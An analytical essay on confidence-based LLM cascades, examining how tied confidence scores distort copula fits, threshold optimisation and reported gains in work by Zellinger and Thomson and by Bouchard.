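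The undetermined part doesn't affect the predicted scores, but ties also distort the estimate of $\theta$. Suppose both models give the top score to the same 45% of questions and the same lower score to the rest. The models agree perfectly, but only 49.5% of question pairs have different scores. Dividing by all pairs gives $\tau = 0.495$ and $\theta = 1.98$, while dividing by the untied pairs gives $\tau = 1$ and an infinite $\theta$. With $\theta = 1.98$, the Gumbel copula predicts that both models are below their top score on 43% of questions, when the true figure is 55%.

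Zellinger and Thomson limit their copulas to scores strictly between $\phi_{\min}$ and $\phi_{\max}$, where the marginal distributions are smooth. This avoids the problem with ties, but a good fit there doesn't show how well the copula model predicts which questions get the top score from both language models.

On held-out questions, a bootstrap test rejected the Gumbel copula in 1 of 60 tests for pairs of Llama models (1.7%) and in 8 of 36 for pairs of OpenAI and Qwen models (22.2%). All eight came from MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K, the three benchmarks with the highest average rates of certainty, so ties may partly explain the higher rejection rate. But the second group also mixes model families, and it had no rejections on XSum, even though GPT-4o Mini returned certainty on 38.1% of questions there.

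### Keeping the optimisation smooth

Cost and accuracy jump when a threshold crosses an atom. In the example with 1,000 answers, a threshold just below 1 passes on at most 55% of them, while a threshold of exactly 1 passes on all of them under Zellinger and Thomson's rule. Gradient-based methods can't handle such a jump, so Zellinger and Thomson let each threshold vary only between $\phi_{\min}$ and $\phi_{\max}$.

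They argue that this loses nothing. With a threshold at $\phi_{\max}$, a model passes every question to the next one, so the cascade might as well drop it. A threshold at $\phi_{\min}$ is equivalent to dropping all later models. They can compare these shorter cascades separately.

The argument holds at the upper end but not quite at the lower one. An answer must score above the threshold to be kept, so a threshold at $\phi_{\min}$ still sends every answer in the lower atom to the next model. A cascade without the later models would keep those answers. The difference disappears if there is no lower atom, as is likely on multiple-choice questions.

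Verbalised confidence needs a different method because its atoms lie inside the range. Moving the threshold between two atoms changes nothing, so the slope there is 0 and gives an optimiser no direction. Trying every combination of thresholds is easier. A three-model cascade has two thresholds, so with 28 distinct values per model there are fewer than 1,000 combinations.

### What the cascade results test

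Zellinger and Thomson compared their method with Bayesian optimisation, a general-purpose search that uses earlier trials to choose the next thresholds. For cascades of three or more models, they report that their method reduced the area under the error-cost curve by an average of 4.3% with about 300 training questions and 10.2% with at most 30. Compared with a search over a fine grid of thresholds, the reductions were 2.0% and 5.6%.

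These averages probably weight each cascade length equally. Of the 26 cascades, ten had two models, ten had three, five had four and one had five. Overall, the average reduction compared with Bayesian optimisation was 1.6%. The method performed about as well as the alternatives on two-model cascades, so the average reduction on the other 16 must have been about 2.6%. The 4.3% fits the published figures if the single five-model cascade, with its 7.2% reduction, counts as much as all ten three-model cascades together.

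All 26 cascades used only Llama models, which returned certainty on at most 0.5% of the questions in any benchmark. Their marginal distributions had almost no mass at the ends, apart from the minimum that the counting rule creates. The gains are evidence for the copula and the smooth optimisation, but the experiments don't test the point masses. Zellinger and Thomson already have the scores for a better test, such as a cascade that includes GPT-4o Mini, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o.

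### Ties in newer work on cascades

Bouchard derives a condition for the best thresholds in a cascade. For answers whose confidence equals a threshold, the expected gain in accuracy from passing them on, divided by the expected extra cost, must be the same at every threshold. The proof assumes a continuous joint density. When many answers share one score, that assumption fails, and the ratio can jump from above the target just before that score to below the target at the score, without ever equalling it.

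Bouchard's exhaustive search avoids this problem by moving tied answers together. A faster search estimates the ratio from a window of up to 100 answers near the threshold, which can include some tied answers and leave out others. If the window fell inside a group of 450 tied answers, the estimate would depend on row order.

Ties can also leave part of a budget unused. Suppose a user can afford to send 70% of the 1,000 questions to a larger model, but the threshold can select only 55% or all of them. The user could spend the rest of the budget by sending a random third of the tied questions. But if the larger model gets 92% of the tied questions right and the small one gets 90%, this raises overall accuracy by only 0.3 points.

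Another of Bouchard's results shows what a low AUROC costs a two-model cascade. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the models' accuracies, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the AUROCs of the first model's score for predicting whether the first and second models are right. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over passing on random questions is

$$p_1(1-p_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac12\right) - p_2(1-p_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac12\right)$$

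The proof assumes continuous scores, but the formula also holds for tied scores if ties are broken at random. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged figures, with $A_2 = 0.5$, the limit of 0.573 allows an average gain of at most 1.3 points, whereas the reported AUROC of 0.79 would have implied 5.0 points.

Some of Bouchard's scores, such as negentropy, could separate answers whose token probability rounds to 1. Negentropy measures how concentrated the probabilities of the listed tokens are, so it still varies with the small probabilities of the alternatives. On MMLU, two-model cascades beat the accuracy of the best affordable single model by 3.58 points when they used the lowest negentropy in each reply, and by 3.50 when they used the lowest token probability. This small difference suggests that breaking such ties adds little, although Bouchard doesn't report how many scores were tied.

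Longer cascades, where Zellinger and Thomson found their gains, may not be worth building. In Bouchard's tests, two-model cascades improved accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Allowing more models gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Bouchard also reports in the ICML abstract that a simple router, which chooses a model before any of them answers, beat the best cascade on four of five datasets.

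For two-model cascades, Zellinger and Thomson themselves recommend a grid search, which needs no copula or fitted distribution. Their grid places a threshold at every 2.5% of the answers, so about 18 of its 40 thresholds would fall on GPT-4o Mini's point mass on MMLU and be identical. Using each distinct score once as a candidate threshold would avoid the duplicates.
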